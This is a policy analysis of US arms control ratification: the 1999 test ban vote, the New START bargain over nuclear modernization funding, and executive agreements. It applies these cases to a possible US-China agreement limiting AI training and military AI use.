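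The 62-senator letter is weaker evidence of hidden support for the treaty than it appears. The 45 Democrats and the 24 Republicans who signed the letter add up to 69, enough to approve the treaty. But if Kyl's count was right, all but 13 Republicans had pledged to vote no, so at least 11 of the Republican signers had already made that pledge. They wanted to spare the country an embarrassing vote, or to put the issue off until Clinton had left office.

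Supporters also blame the White House. Clinton praised the treaty in two State of the Union addresses but didn't appoint anyone to run the campaign, although he had done so for NATO expansion in 1998. The main lobbying effort began only after Lott had scheduled the vote. Bower considers presidential leadership the chief difference between the two treaties. White House staff held back because they feared that a public campaign would make the treaty a test of party loyalty. Their restraint would have been sensible if they had used the two years to negotiate with Republicans, but they did little of that.

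Better management would have helped only if there was something to negotiate. The six Democratic conditions would have guaranteed money for stewardship and required the president to withdraw if a warhead needed testing. But no condition could make the ban temporary or permit very small tests, because the treaty barred reservations to its articles. American negotiators had earlier sought a ten-year escape clause and an allowance for low-yield tests, both of which appealed to moderate Republicans, but other governments had made them give these up.

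Objections on the merits, which Kyl's group had gathered early, probably account for most of the 51 votes against the treaty. Because the administration was not paying attention, nobody on its side discovered this opposition in time or seriously tried to reduce it. Partisanship seems to have mattered most at the end, when it led the Senate to formally reject a treaty it could have shelved.

The ban's permanence made all the doubts harder to answer, because senators had to judge whether the warheads and the monitoring network would be good enough indefinitely. Forecasts about AI are even less reliable. If an AI agreement had a fixed term with an option to renew, hesitant senators would not have to judge so far ahead, but China might then plan for the day the limits ended.

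### The treaty since 1999

The day after the vote, Clinton said the United States would continue to refrain from testing. The treaty went back to the Foreign Relations Committee when that Congress ended, and the Senate has not voted on it again. *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the CTBT* (2009) reports that Barack Obama made approval part of his arms control agenda, and argues that the Senate could have avoided the 1999 defeat. Kimball (2025) reports that the Trump administration has declared that it will not seek the Senate's consent.

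By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified the treaty, most recently Tonga. It still lacks nine of the 44 it needs. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists them:

- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

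Russia presented its decision as matching the American position, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

Countries have nevertheless conducted fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. Much of that restraint depends on voluntary moratoriums, and the American one became less certain on October 30, 2025, when Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests would involve no nuclear explosions (Madhani, 2025). Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 42* noted that Trump gave a different account on television and said that Russia and China were testing secretly underground. Energy officials later tried to talk the White House out of explosive tests, but a White House official said that "nothing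 has been eliminated from consideration", according to a news report republished by the University of Arizona.

The United States had not resumed explosive nuclear testing by early October 2026, although American law would not prevent it from doing so. A 1992 statute banned underground tests after September 1996 unless another country tested, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all done so. The United States aims to be able to conduct an underground test within 24 to 36 months of a president's order.

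## New START and the money for nuclear modernization, 2010 to 2026

On April 8, 2010, President Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitri Medvedev, signed New START in Prague. It replaced START I, which had expired in December 2009, ending American inspections of Russia's long-range nuclear forces. The Senate approved the new treaty in December 2010. By then Obama had proposed spending about $85 billion over ten years on nuclear warheads and the laboratories and factories that maintain them.

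New START required each country to reduce its deployed long-range warheads to 1,550 and its deployed missiles and bombers to 700 within seven years. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and excluded short-range weapons and warheads in storage. Kristensen, in *Senate Approval of New START Moves Nuclear Arms Control Forward*, points out that the treaty did not require either country to destroy a single warhead. The United States planned to keep all 14 of its missile submarines and up to 420 of its 450 land-based missiles. Because the treaty required such small cuts, much of the Senate debate was about the condition of the weapons that would remain.

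### A plan required by law

Republicans wanted modernization, which meant replacing and upgrading warheads, the factories that make them, and the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. They could cite Robert Gates, defense secretary under both George W. Bush and Obama, who said in October 2008 that the country could not keep a credible deterrent with fewer weapons unless it modernized or resumed nuclear testing.

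A year later Congress put the demand into law. Section 1251 of the defense act for fiscal 2010, which the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters* reprints, required a report on plans for the warheads, the weapons complex and the delivery systems, but provided no money for them. The administration had to submit the report by the time it sent the Senate a successor to START I.

On December 15, 2009, all 40 Republican senators and Joe Lieberman, an independent, wrote to Obama that the act required a plan "to modernize the U.S. nuclear deterrent". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *What the strategic posture commission really says about nuclear reductions and modernization* (2010) called this a gross distortion, because the act spoke of modernizing the weapons complex and keeping the stockpile safe and reliable. The number of signatures mattered more than the wording,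 because 41 senators were seven more than needed to block a treaty.

Obama had started to respond before he signed the treaty. In February 2010 he asked for $7.0 billion for the weapons complex in fiscal 2011, an increase of nearly 10 percent. The White House fact sheet *The New START Treaty*, issued when he sent the treaty to the Senate in May, put the ten-year total at $80 billion. Walker's *Senate Consideration of New START* reports that Senators John McCain and Jon Kyl had already called the planned increases "woefully inadequate". In November the administration raised its figures.

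| Fiscal years | May 2010 plan | November 2010 plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $7.0 billion | $7.0 billion |
| 2012 to 2016 | $37.5 billion | $41.6 billion |
| 2017 to 2020 | $35.4 billion | $36.9 to $37.7 billion |
| Ten-year total | $80 billion | $85.4 to $86.2 billion |

### How much of the money was new

Most of the $80 billion would have been spent without a treaty. The weapons complex received $6.4 billion in fiscal 2010, so ten more years at that level would have cost $64 billion before inflation. In *Progress in Defining Nuclear Modernization Requirements*, a memo to their Republican colleagues, Kyl and Corker (2010) estimated that about $70 billion of the first plan would only maintain current operations. That left about $10 billion for new work, half from the Pentagon's budget and half from savings that depended on low inflation. The two senators doubted those savings would appear.

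They also objected to the timing. Much of the increase in the May plan came after 2015, when Obama might no longer be president. The November plan moved more of it forward, adding $4.1 billion between 2012 and 2016. Kyl and Corker broke the addition down roughly as follows:

- $1.7 billion for construction and maintenance at various sites
- $1.1 billion for contractors' pensions
- $1.0 billion for work on the warheads themselves
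- $340 million for a plutonium building at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and a uranium building at Oak Ridge, Tennessee

The pension payments did not fund modernization, and the government owed them anyway. Without them, the November addition was about $3 billion over five years.

Missiles, submarines and bombers were a separate item, which the May fact sheet put at "well over $100 billion" over the decade, including the upkeep of existing forces and some replacements. People who describe the New START bargain as worth more than $185 billion are adding this to the $85 billion. But the autumn's bargaining produced no additional money for delivery systems, only somewhat clearer statements of intent. The *November 2010 Update to the National Defense Authorization Act of FY2010* (2010) left the May estimates for these systems unchanged. They included $29.4 billion for new submarines through 2020 and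 $1.7 billion for a new bomber through 2015, with no figure yet for a new land-based missile. The existing submarines would start to retire in 2027 whether or not the Senate approved the treaty.

### Kyl's negotiation

Kyl, who had quietly gathered the votes against the test ban in 1999, was now the Republican whip, second in his party's Senate leadership. He specialized in nuclear weapons, and some colleagues followed his lead, so the White House had good reason to think he could bring other votes with him.

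Over the summer, according to Brookings, Senate committees held more than 20 hearings and briefings, and the administration answered almost 1,000 written questions. By August most of the questions about the treaty itself seemed settled, and the debate shifted to the budget. Senators had some reason to doubt that the money would arrive. At a 2010 hearing whose transcript the U.S. Strategic Command published, a speaker complained that House appropriators had declined to fund the full 2011 request. In late September the administration obtained an exception for the weapons complex in a stopgap budget, which gave the complex its increase but held nearly every other program at its 2010 level.

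In the November elections Republicans won the House and gained Senate seats. On November 16 Kyl said he did not think the Senate could finish with the treaty before the new Congress met. A Senate staffer told the Arms Control Association that "the price for New START just went up". On November 17 the administration released the larger spending plan.

Kyl and Corker welcomed the new figures in their memo of November 24 and then listed what was still missing. They wanted:

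- earlier and more secure funding for the plutonium and uranium buildings
- a letter from the Pentagon committing it to new nuclear-capable delivery systems
- no further cuts to the American stockpile without matching Russian ones
- assurances from the congressional committees that controlled the money

The administration refused to seek advance funding for the two buildings. Their designs were only 45 percent complete, and estimates for the plutonium building had already risen from $2 billion to between $3.7 billion and $5.8 billion. The administration preferred to wait until the designs were 90 percent complete and it knew the cost.

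Obama went ahead without Kyl in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. Waiting looked risky because Republicans would go from 42 seats in December to 47 in January, so the treaty would need 14 Republican votes instead of nine if every senator voted. According to Physics Today's *START clears Senate on 71-26 vote* (2010), the Senate had never before approved an arms control treaty in a lame-duck session.

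### The dispute over missile defense

Republicans also feared that New START would limit American missile defenses. Its preamble recognized a relationship between offensive and defensive weapons, and one article barred both countries from putting interceptors in launchers built for long-range missiles. The head of the Missile Defense Agency testified that he had no plans to do so, since building a new silo would cost less than converting an old one.

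Russia caused more trouble by declaring, on the day of the signing, that the treaty could last only if the United States refrained from building up its missile defenses, and that a threatening buildup could justify withdrawal. Senators worried that a future president would limit missile defense for fear of losing the treaty. Brookings thought the threat was empty because Russia had said much the same about START I and then kept to that treaty, even after the United States left the ABM Treaty.

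Some Republicans tried to amend the treaty. Any amendment would have reopened the negotiations. The Senate parliamentarian had recently ruled that senators could amend even the preamble, but the 58 Democrats and independents were enough to defeat any amendment.

Obama instead wrote to the Senate's party leaders on December 18 to assure them that the treaty placed no limits on missile defense programs. He also promised that, as long as he was president and Congress provided the money, the United States would deploy effective defenses "regardless of Russia's actions". He planned to complete all four phases of a missile defense system in Europe, though he said changes in technology or the threat could alter the later phases.

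Senators turned much of this into a condition. Before the treaty took effect, the president had to certify that it was American policy to keep improving missile defenses, and to tell Russia so. Obama made the certification in February 2011 (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2011). In January, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, had rejected the Senate's claim that the preamble was not legally binding, according to the Congressional Record (2011). Russia approved the treaty anyway. Each government had reassured its own legislature without having to change the treaty's text.

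The assurance held only in part, because the Obama administration canceled the fourth phase of the European system in 2013. By then the treaty had been in force for two years, and the senators who had relied on the letter could not change their votes.

### The conditions and the vote

The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Senate Executive Report 111-6* recommended approval with 10 conditions, 3 understandings and 13 declarations, and senators added more on the floor. Under one condition, if Congress appropriated too little for the ten-year plan, the president had to report within 60 days on how he would make up the shortfall and whether staying in the treaty still served the national interest. The condition gave disappointed senators an occasion to complain, but a shortfall would not by itself end the treaty.

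On December 22, 2010, the Senate approved New START by 71 to 26. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298* shows 56 Democrats, 2 independents and 13 Republicans in favor. Three Republicans did not vote, so approval required 65 votes, and the treaty would have failed if seven supporters had switched sides. The Washington Times (2010) reported that no ratified arms control pact of its kind had received fewer votes, while George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia had passed by 95 to 0.

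### Whose votes did the money buy?

The money for nuclear modernization did not win Senator Jon Kyl's vote. A Foreign Policy In Focus article on the lessons of the vote argued that the White House had given him a larger role than he deserved. He raised a new objection whenever the administration answered an old one, and he kept objecting after it added $5 billion. On this view, Obama could have won approval sooner and for less by recognizing that Kyl would never support the treaty.

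The modernization money probably had little effect on Kyl's vote, but it may have helped win other Republican votes. Lamar Alexander, a Tennessee Republican, told the Senate on December 21, 2010, that he would vote yes. One of the first reasons he gave was that the president "has committed to an $85 billion 10-year plan" for nuclear weapons (Alexander 2010, *New START Treaty*). He also cited inspections, the military's assurances on missile defense, and the support of six former Republican secretaries of state. Five of those secretaries had listed the modernization money among the reasons for Republicans to vote yes, in a newspaper article that Alexander entered in the record.

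Alexander had also sought a firmer promise than Kyl had obtained. On December 16 he and another Republican, Thad Cochran, joined two Democrats, Daniel Inouye and Dianne Feinstein, in a letter to Obama. All four had a say in appropriating the money. They promised to support both the treaty and full funding, and asked Obama to request the funds every year and to treat the weapons complex as defense if he limited nondefense spending. Obama agreed on December 20. The promise was more credible than a budget projection because the exchange committed both the president and some of the senators who would write the spending bills.

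Bob Corker, who had signed the November memo with Kyl, also voted yes. He and Alexander both represented Tennessee, where the government planned to build the uranium plant at an estimated cost of $4.2 billion to $6.5 billion. In the spring, Corker had indicated general support for a new agreement, so the money may have done more to keep his vote than to win it. Richard Lugar needed no such incentive, because he had endorsed the treaty in March, before the ten-year plan existed.

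Other Republicans had reasons to vote no that more spending could not remove. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center noted that McCain and Lindsey Graham had considered supporting the treaty. McCain had just survived a primary challenge from the right, and Graham expected one. Krepon thought most Republican senators might be relying on partisanship to protect them from such challenges. Brookings, by contrast, attributed the 13 Republican votes for the treaty to the national security case for it.

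The money seems to have helped mainly by giving Republicans who already leaned toward the treaty an answer to their party's best-known objection. Because Kyl had defined the problem, Alexander and others could say it was solved once the White House met most of his demands. We can't tell how many of the 13 Republicans who voted for the treaty would have opposed it without that answer. It could have lost six of their votes and still passed.

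### The price per vote

Dividing the spending by the 13 Republican votes gives very different results depending on which money counts.

| Spending | Amount | Per Republican vote |
|---|---|---|
| The whole ten-year plan for the weapons complex | About $85 billion | $6.5 billion |
| New work in the May and November plans, by Kyl and Corker's count | About $16 billion | $1.2 billion |
| The November addition for 2012 to 2016 | $4.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
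| The same addition without pensions | About $3 billion | $0.2 billion |

The $6.5 billion figure far overstates the price of ratification, because the United States would have kept its weapons complex running without New START. The $0.3 billion figure leaves out whatever part of the May plan Obama had included with the Senate in mind. But Obama also wanted much of the new work himself, since his own review of nuclear policy had called for it, so the spending was not entirely a concession.

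Dividing the spending by 13 votes is misleading in any case. Some of the 13 senators would have voted yes without the spending, and the same uranium plant could reassure one senator or ten at no extra cost. The true price would be the difference between what the country spent with the treaty and what it would have spent without it. It is uncertain whether the treaty raised or lowered spending, though Krepon argued that shelving it would have left the laboratories with less money, presumably because Democrats would have had less reason to vote for the funding.

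### The promise after 2010

In February 2011 Obama ordered yearly updates of the section 1251 report, as he had told Alexander he would. The modernization budget became harder to protect that August, when Congress passed the Budget Control Act after a standoff over the federal debt limit. Obama had promised the senators that he would treat the weapons complex as defense if he limited other spending, but that promise did not protect it from the new law, which capped defense spending too.

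Reif (2013), in *New START and Nuclear Modernization Funding*, reported that both the administration's requests and Congress's appropriations had fallen short of the 2010 projections. The plutonium building at Los Alamos was affected most: in early 2012 the administration proposed delaying it by at least five years, though Kyl and Corker had wanted to speed up its construction.

Republicans accused Obama of breaking his word. According to Reif, the House Armed Services Committee tried to block money for carrying out New START. Obama did request less than he had planned, but Congress also appropriated less, and the Republican House had itself voted for the caps. The figures in the November plan were also explicitly projections that the government would adjust each year. The committee's effort did not stop the United States from completing its reductions by the February 2018 deadline.

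The shortfall was temporary. Every two years the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan budget agency, estimates the cost of all American nuclear forces over the next decade. Its estimates have more than doubled since 2017. The figures in the table come from CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2019 to 2028*, the Arms Control Association's *Projected Cost of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Rises* and CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025).

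| Estimate published | Years covered | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2017 to 2026 | $400 billion |
| 2019 | 2019 to 2028 | $494 billion |
| 2021 | 2021 to 2030 | $634 billion |
| 2023 | 2023 to 2032 | $756 billion |
| 2025 | 2025 to 2034 | $946 billion |

Part of the rise occurs because each estimate drops two early years and adds two later ones, when more of the new weapons will be in production. The newest total includes $357 billion to operate and sustain the forces, $309 billion to modernize delivery systems and the weapons they carry, and $72 billion for laboratories and factories. Another $79 billion would modernize command, communications and early warning, and $129 billion allows for costs above the government's own budgets. The total still leaves out an 81 percent cost overrun on Sentinel, the new land-based missile, as Landay reported for Reuters.

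These totals are not directly comparable to the 2010 figure of $85 billion, which covered only the weapons complex. The New START bargain also did not cause most of the increase. In 2010 the administration had not estimated the cost of a new land-based missile, and three later administrations and several Congresses chose to continue the programs as they became more expensive.

### The treaty ends and the spending continues

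New START took effect on February 5, 2011, with a ten-year term. On February 3, 2021, two days before it would have expired, the United States and Russia extended it for five more years, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) records. The treaty's text provided for an extension, so President Joe Biden did not need another Senate vote, and senators had no second chance to ask for something in return for their votes. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

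The spending continued. In March 2026 the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* (2026) reported the increase in the whole defense budget. Later that year, according to Defense Daily, the House Armed Services Committee advanced a bill that would cap spending by the National Nuclear Security Administration at $32 billion in fiscal 2027. The agency runs the weapons complex but also does other work, so only part of that sum is for warheads. The November 2010 plan called for the complex to receive less than $10 billion in 2020.

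New START was in force for fifteen years, but it provided only about nine years of inspections and eight years of binding ceilings. The ceilings became binding in February 2018, after the seven years allowed for reductions. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would still respect the limits. Supporters of the bargain can say that the $4.1 billion added in exchange was modest and went to programs the country needed anyway. It still looks like a good trade, particularly since American inspectors had no access in the year before the vote.

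Critics can answer that the programs would outlast the treaty, because a new submarine or missile serves for decades and each program creates jobs and contracts that make it harder to cancel. Kristensen warned in 2010 that the United States would have to balance modernization against its goal of persuading other countries that it was reducing the role of nuclear weapons. President Obama had also promised to pursue these programs "for as long as I am President," which left him poorly placed to lead Democrats against them. The sums above do not include that commitment, which may have been a larger concession than the November money.

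The strength of the critics' argument depends on what Obama would have done without a treaty to pass. His first budget increase came before the signing, and the submarines, missiles and factories were all aging, so he would probably have replaced most of them. He might have moved more slowly or dropped one of the new systems, but the treaty debate made either choice harder. Republicans who voted yes in 2010 took the opposite risk, because the treaty committed the country for ten years while the money depended on later budgets. For several years it looked as if they would get less money than they had been promised, but by 2026 the treaty's limits had ended and the programs they had asked for were larger than anyone had promised. If supporters of a fixed-term AI restraint treaty won votes by agreeing to permanent military programs, those programs could also outlast the treaty's limits.

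## Agreements made without a two-thirds vote

The Senate has not approved a major arms control treaty since New START in 2010. Presidents have kept making agreements with other governments, including with China on AI, but mostly in forms that don't require a two-thirds Senate vote.

### Why fewer treaties reach the Senate

From 1930 to 1999 the Senate approved an average of just over 15 treaties a year, according to the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and her co-authors. President George W. Bush sent it well over 100 treaties in eight years, and it approved most of them. Barack Obama sent 38, and the Senate had approved only 15 when he left office. Bellinger (2016), in *Senate Approves Two More Treaties, Bringing Obama Administration's Treaty Record to Fifteen*, counted nine approvals in Obama's first term and six, covering fisheries and extradition, in his second.

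In his first two years, Donald Trump sent the Senate one treaty, an amendment to a fisheries agreement. Bromund (2019), in *Treaties in the Age of Donald Trump*, objected that Trump had completed only one fewer treaty in those years than Obama had in his last two. But the Senate approved six of Obama's pending treaties after he left office, so the comparison is a poor measure of how many new treaties the Senate was receiving. A U.S. Senate list from August 2026 shows two treaties from the 2023–24 Congress and one from the next, dated six days before Trump returned to office. Trump has since sent the Senate tax conventions with Croatia, according to The American Presidency Project.

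The two-thirds rule is part of the explanation. Most recent treaties have passed by unanimous consent, so one determined senator could stop them, and a president who insisted on a debate would use up floor time and might still lose. Roll Call's *The Senate's treaty oversight has atrophied just as it's needed most* (2022) describes work by the political scientist Jeffrey Peake, who found that most of the treaties sent to the Senate languished without a vote and that Bush and Obama made 95 percent of their international agreements as executive agreements. Demand for some treaties may also have fallen, since the United States already had tax and extradition treaties with most countries. Hathaway and her co-authors doubt another explanation, that treaty-making simply fell off after a boom in the 1990s, because presidents were still making plenty of agreements by other means.

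A treaty can still pass quickly when Democrats and Republicans both support it. In August 2022 the Senate approved the admission of Finland and Sweden to NATO by 95 to 1, according to the U.S. Senate's *Treaties with Floor Status Actions in the Current Congress*. The vote came 23 days after President Biden sent the Senate the protocols.

### Four forms of agreement

A president has four main ways to make an agreement with another government.

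| Form | Votes required | Legal force | How the United States leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators voting | Binding in international law | The president gives notice under the treaty's terms |
| Congressional-executive agreement | A House majority and, in practice, 60 senators | Binding in international law | The president usually gives notice, but any law Congress passed stays in force |
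| Sole executive agreement | None | Binding in international law, with less authority at home | The president gives notice |
| Political commitment | None | Not binding | The president stops observing it |

A congressional-executive agreement passes as an ordinary law, which opponents can filibuster, so it needs 60 votes in the Senate. That is seven fewer than a treaty needs, but the agreement must also pass the House.

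Supporters of an AI restraint agreement would gain more from avoiding the two-thirds vote. A treaty that limited private companies would probably need a law to carry it out, so its supporters would need 67 senators for the treaty and then 60 senators and a House majority for the law. If Congress authorized the agreement and the domestic rules in the same act, supporters would need 60 senators and a House majority only once.

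Hathaway has argued that an agreement Congress approves after negotiation is legally almost interchangeable with a treaty. Other constitutional scholars disagree. Ladha names Laurence Tribe among them and cites the objection that the Constitution deliberately made treaties harder to approve than laws, partly to protect the states. The Justice Department has concluded that Congress may authorize a president to substantially change American obligations even under an existing arms control treaty.

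Congressional-executive agreements are rare, though. About 93 percent of American agreements never get a vote in either house after negotiation, and Ladha counts only one congressional-executive agreement in arms control, the 1972 agreement on missile launchers. Senators may simply dislike losing their special role. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared that major arms limits should come only as treaties. The declaration can't stop Congress from passing a law, but a president seeking 60 votes would be asking some senators to ignore it.

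A sole executive agreement avoids Congress altogether. The Supreme Court has upheld some, including one that settled financial claims against a foreign government. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) reports that the State Department has relied on the president's constitutional powers alone for some agreements, including a security agreement with Ukraine. But the courts have never clearly defined the limits of those powers, and a company ordered to stop training a model would have good reason to challenge them in court.

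Political commitments are even easier to make, and governments already use them for AI. The same study lists a multilateral "Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy" among the non-binding instruments that the State Department has reported to Congress.

### Would limits on AI training need Congress?

A 1961 law, now 22 U.S.C. 2573, restricts what a president can do without Congress. A president may not rely on the law's chapter of the U.S. Code "or any other Act" to "obligate" the country to make militarily significant cuts in its forces or armaments, or to accept such limits on them, except by treaty or under a further law. Reagan cited this law against observing SALT II and then disregarded it as president, so it is not much of an obstacle to a president who prefers informal restraint.

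It is unclear whether the law would cover a limit on commercial AI training. It might, because a model trained for business customers may also find software vulnerabilities or help plan military operations, and a cap on training would limit what the armed forces could later buy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American labs needed to keep their technological lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, an agreement that slowed the labs would be militarily significant.

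However, the law refers to the armed forces and armaments "of the United States", and a company's training run is neither. Many limits on civilian industry could weaken the military indirectly. If all of them counted, an agreement on shipbuilding subsidies or aircraft fuel might need a treaty, and the word "armaments" does not easily support that reading. The verb "obligate" also seems to exclude political commitments, because they create no legal obligation. And a president could claim to be acting under the Constitution rather than under "this chapter or any other Act".

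The narrower reading fits the wording of the 1961 law better if an agreement covers only commercial training. But such an agreement would be easy to evade, because either government could move a forbidden training run to a military laboratory. An agreement that China and the United States both trusted would probably have to cover military systems too, and the 1961 law would then very likely apply if the agreement was binding. Even then, an ordinary law would satisfy the requirement, and a president would probably need one anyway to control the companies.

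### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear program and accept closer inspection in return for relief from economic sanctions. The Obama administration treated the deal as a political commitment, so the Senate never voted on it as a treaty.

The Senate would almost certainly have rejected the Iran nuclear deal as a treaty. In March 2015, during the talks, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and 46 other Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders. They warned that the next president could revoke an agreement Congress had not approved, and that later Congresses could change its terms. The 47 signers were 13 more than the number needed to block a treaty.

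Congress then passed a law, which Obama signed in May 2015, that required him to submit the agreement for review and stopped him from lifting statutory sanctions during the review. Congress could pass a resolution of disapproval, but Obama could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

This meant that the deal's opponents needed two-thirds of the Senate, whereas a treaty's supporters normally do. Under the review law, 34 senators could sustain a veto, and 41 could prevent a vote on the resolution of disapproval. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on the resolution, two short of the 60 required, and the deal took effect despite the opposition of a Senate majority.

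In May 2018 Trump withdrew from the deal and began restoring sanctions. He needed no vote to do so, as Cotton had predicted in his letter. When President Biden later tried to return to the deal, 49 of the 50 Republican senators essentially promised that the next Republican president would withdraw again, according to Roll Call. Marco Rubio, then a senator, said agreements of this kind "are very likely to vanish with the election of a new president".

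Republicans also demanded that any new deal come to the Senate as a treaty. David Koplow, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Roll Call that this was "really about the desire to kill" the deal. His view gained some support in June 2026, when the Trump administration signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding with Iran. The State Department handled it as a non-binding instrument resting on the president's authority alone.

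The Iran deal shows that a president can carry out an important agreement with the support of 42 senators. But it was unusually easy for the US to do its part without new legislation, because existing laws let the president waive sanctions. An AI agreement would require the US to restrain private companies, and a political commitment gives a president no new power over them. The method used in 2015 would therefore suit promises about the government's own conduct, such as how the military uses AI, much better than a halt to commercial training.

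### Do treaties last longer?

Supporters of the treaty process argue that a Senate vote makes an American promise last longer. The United States left all of the agreements below by presidential decision, which seems at first to support their argument.

| Agreement | Form | American participation | President who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Treaty | 1972 to 2002, almost 30 years | George W. Bush |
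| INF Treaty | Treaty | 1988 to 2019, 31 years | Donald Trump |
| Open Skies Treaty, on surveillance flights | Treaty | 2002 to 2020, almost 19 years | Donald Trump |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | 2015 to 2018, less than 3 years | Donald Trump |

The treaties lasted far longer, but the reason may be their support in both parties rather than their legal form. An agreement that wins two-thirds of the Senate already has that support, so the next president is less likely to want to leave it. The Iran deal had almost no Republican support. Even if Obama had won Senate approval for it as a treaty, Trump could have left it in 2018 about as easily.

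No court has stopped a president from leaving a treaty. The main case, *Goldwater v. Carter*, began when members of Congress sued President Carter over his decision to end the 1954 defense treaty with Taiwan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed in 1979 without deciding whether he had the power to end the treaty. Four justices thought the question was for the president and Congress to settle. Justice Lewis Powell provided the fifth vote for dismissal because Congress had taken no formal action against Carter. If it had, he wrote, the Court would have had a duty to decide.

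In the nineteenth century, presidents generally ended treaties together with Congress, and withdrawing without Congress became normal only in the twentieth. When members of the House sued over Bush's exit from the ABM Treaty, a federal court dismissed that case too, partly because the members could not show a personal injury.

Congress has since tried to restrict presidents' power to withdraw. A 2019 law required 120 days' notice to Congress before the United States announced its withdrawal from Open Skies. Trump notified the other parties in 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department argued that the requirement was unconstitutional because the power to withdraw belongs to the president alone. In 2023 Congress barred any president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested that law. It would give a court the formal conflict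 that Powell had found missing, but someone would still have to show a right to sue, and Congress dropped a provision that would have created a process for either house to authorize a suit.

A treaty usually gives other countries some warning before a member withdraws. The ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties each required six months' notice, whereas Trump left the Iran deal at once. Six months was short compared with the years needed to build a new missile force, but in AI development it could be long enough for the other side to train a new model. It could also be long enough for a government planning to leave to prepare in secret.

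The most durable part of an AI agreement might be the American law that carried it out. Withdrawing from a treaty doesn't repeal the statutes Congress passed alongside it, because repeal takes another act of Congress. If Congress had written a limit on training runs into law, American companies would still have to obey it after a president withdrew from the agreement. Senators who feared unilateral restraint would therefore want the limit to lapse if the agreement ended, which would let the president end the limit by withdrawing.

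### What the president must tell Congress

Since 1972 the Case-Zablocki Act has required the executive branch to send Congress the international agreements it doesn't submit as treaties. Amendments that took effect in September 2023 extended the requirement to important non-binding instruments, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. The State Department must now report each month, provide the texts and explain the legal authority for each agreement or instrument.

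A non-binding instrument counts if it could reasonably have a significant effect on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks about it in writing. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee used this power to request the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people deported from the United States, and the administration then submitted diplomatic notes. One member of the minority can therefore demand a text without any colleague's agreement, though this is a much weaker power than a vote.

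The State Department has a poor record of reporting agreements on time. According to the Cato Institute's *Congress Can’t Police Foreign Deals It Doesn’t Know About*, the auditors found in June 2026 that nearly a third of the 311 unclassified agreements and instruments reported between October 2023 and March 2025 were late. Congress learned of one agreement almost five months after the government concluded it. The publisher of Lawfare, a legal website, has sued the department over missing and late publications, and on August 31, 2026 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed.

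Two gaps in the law matter for AI. First, it excludes non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The Defense Department has identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements, according to scholars cited by the Cato Institute. Second, the law requires officials to write down binding oral agreements but has no explicit requirement to write down non-binding ones.

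### The American and Chinese understandings of 2026

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, took their first steps on AI in September that year, during Xi's state visit to Washington. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" (Trump's preferred term for AI) and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

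These are modest political commitments. The White House announced them in a fact sheet, and they oblige neither government to restrain any AI system. American officials seemed anxious to keep it that way. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). On November 11 the Russian state news outlet Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

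Later that month Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and reached an understanding on military AI. It did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster. The public learned of it on November 20, when Bessent described it on television.

Bessent first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version could cover a missile defense system that picks its own targets in seconds, while the second might cover only the decision to start a campaign. He did not explain what would count as major, or whether a person who approved a machine's recommendation without time to check it would count as involved. Without an agreed text, neither government could easily show that the other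 had broken its word.

The Shenzhen understanding still goes further than the September steps by addressing what the two armed forces may do, not only what their governments will discuss. If it were binding, it might well count as a militarily significant limit on the armed forces, and Trump would then have needed a treaty or a law. As an oral political commitment, it needed neither, and either leader can drop it without notice.

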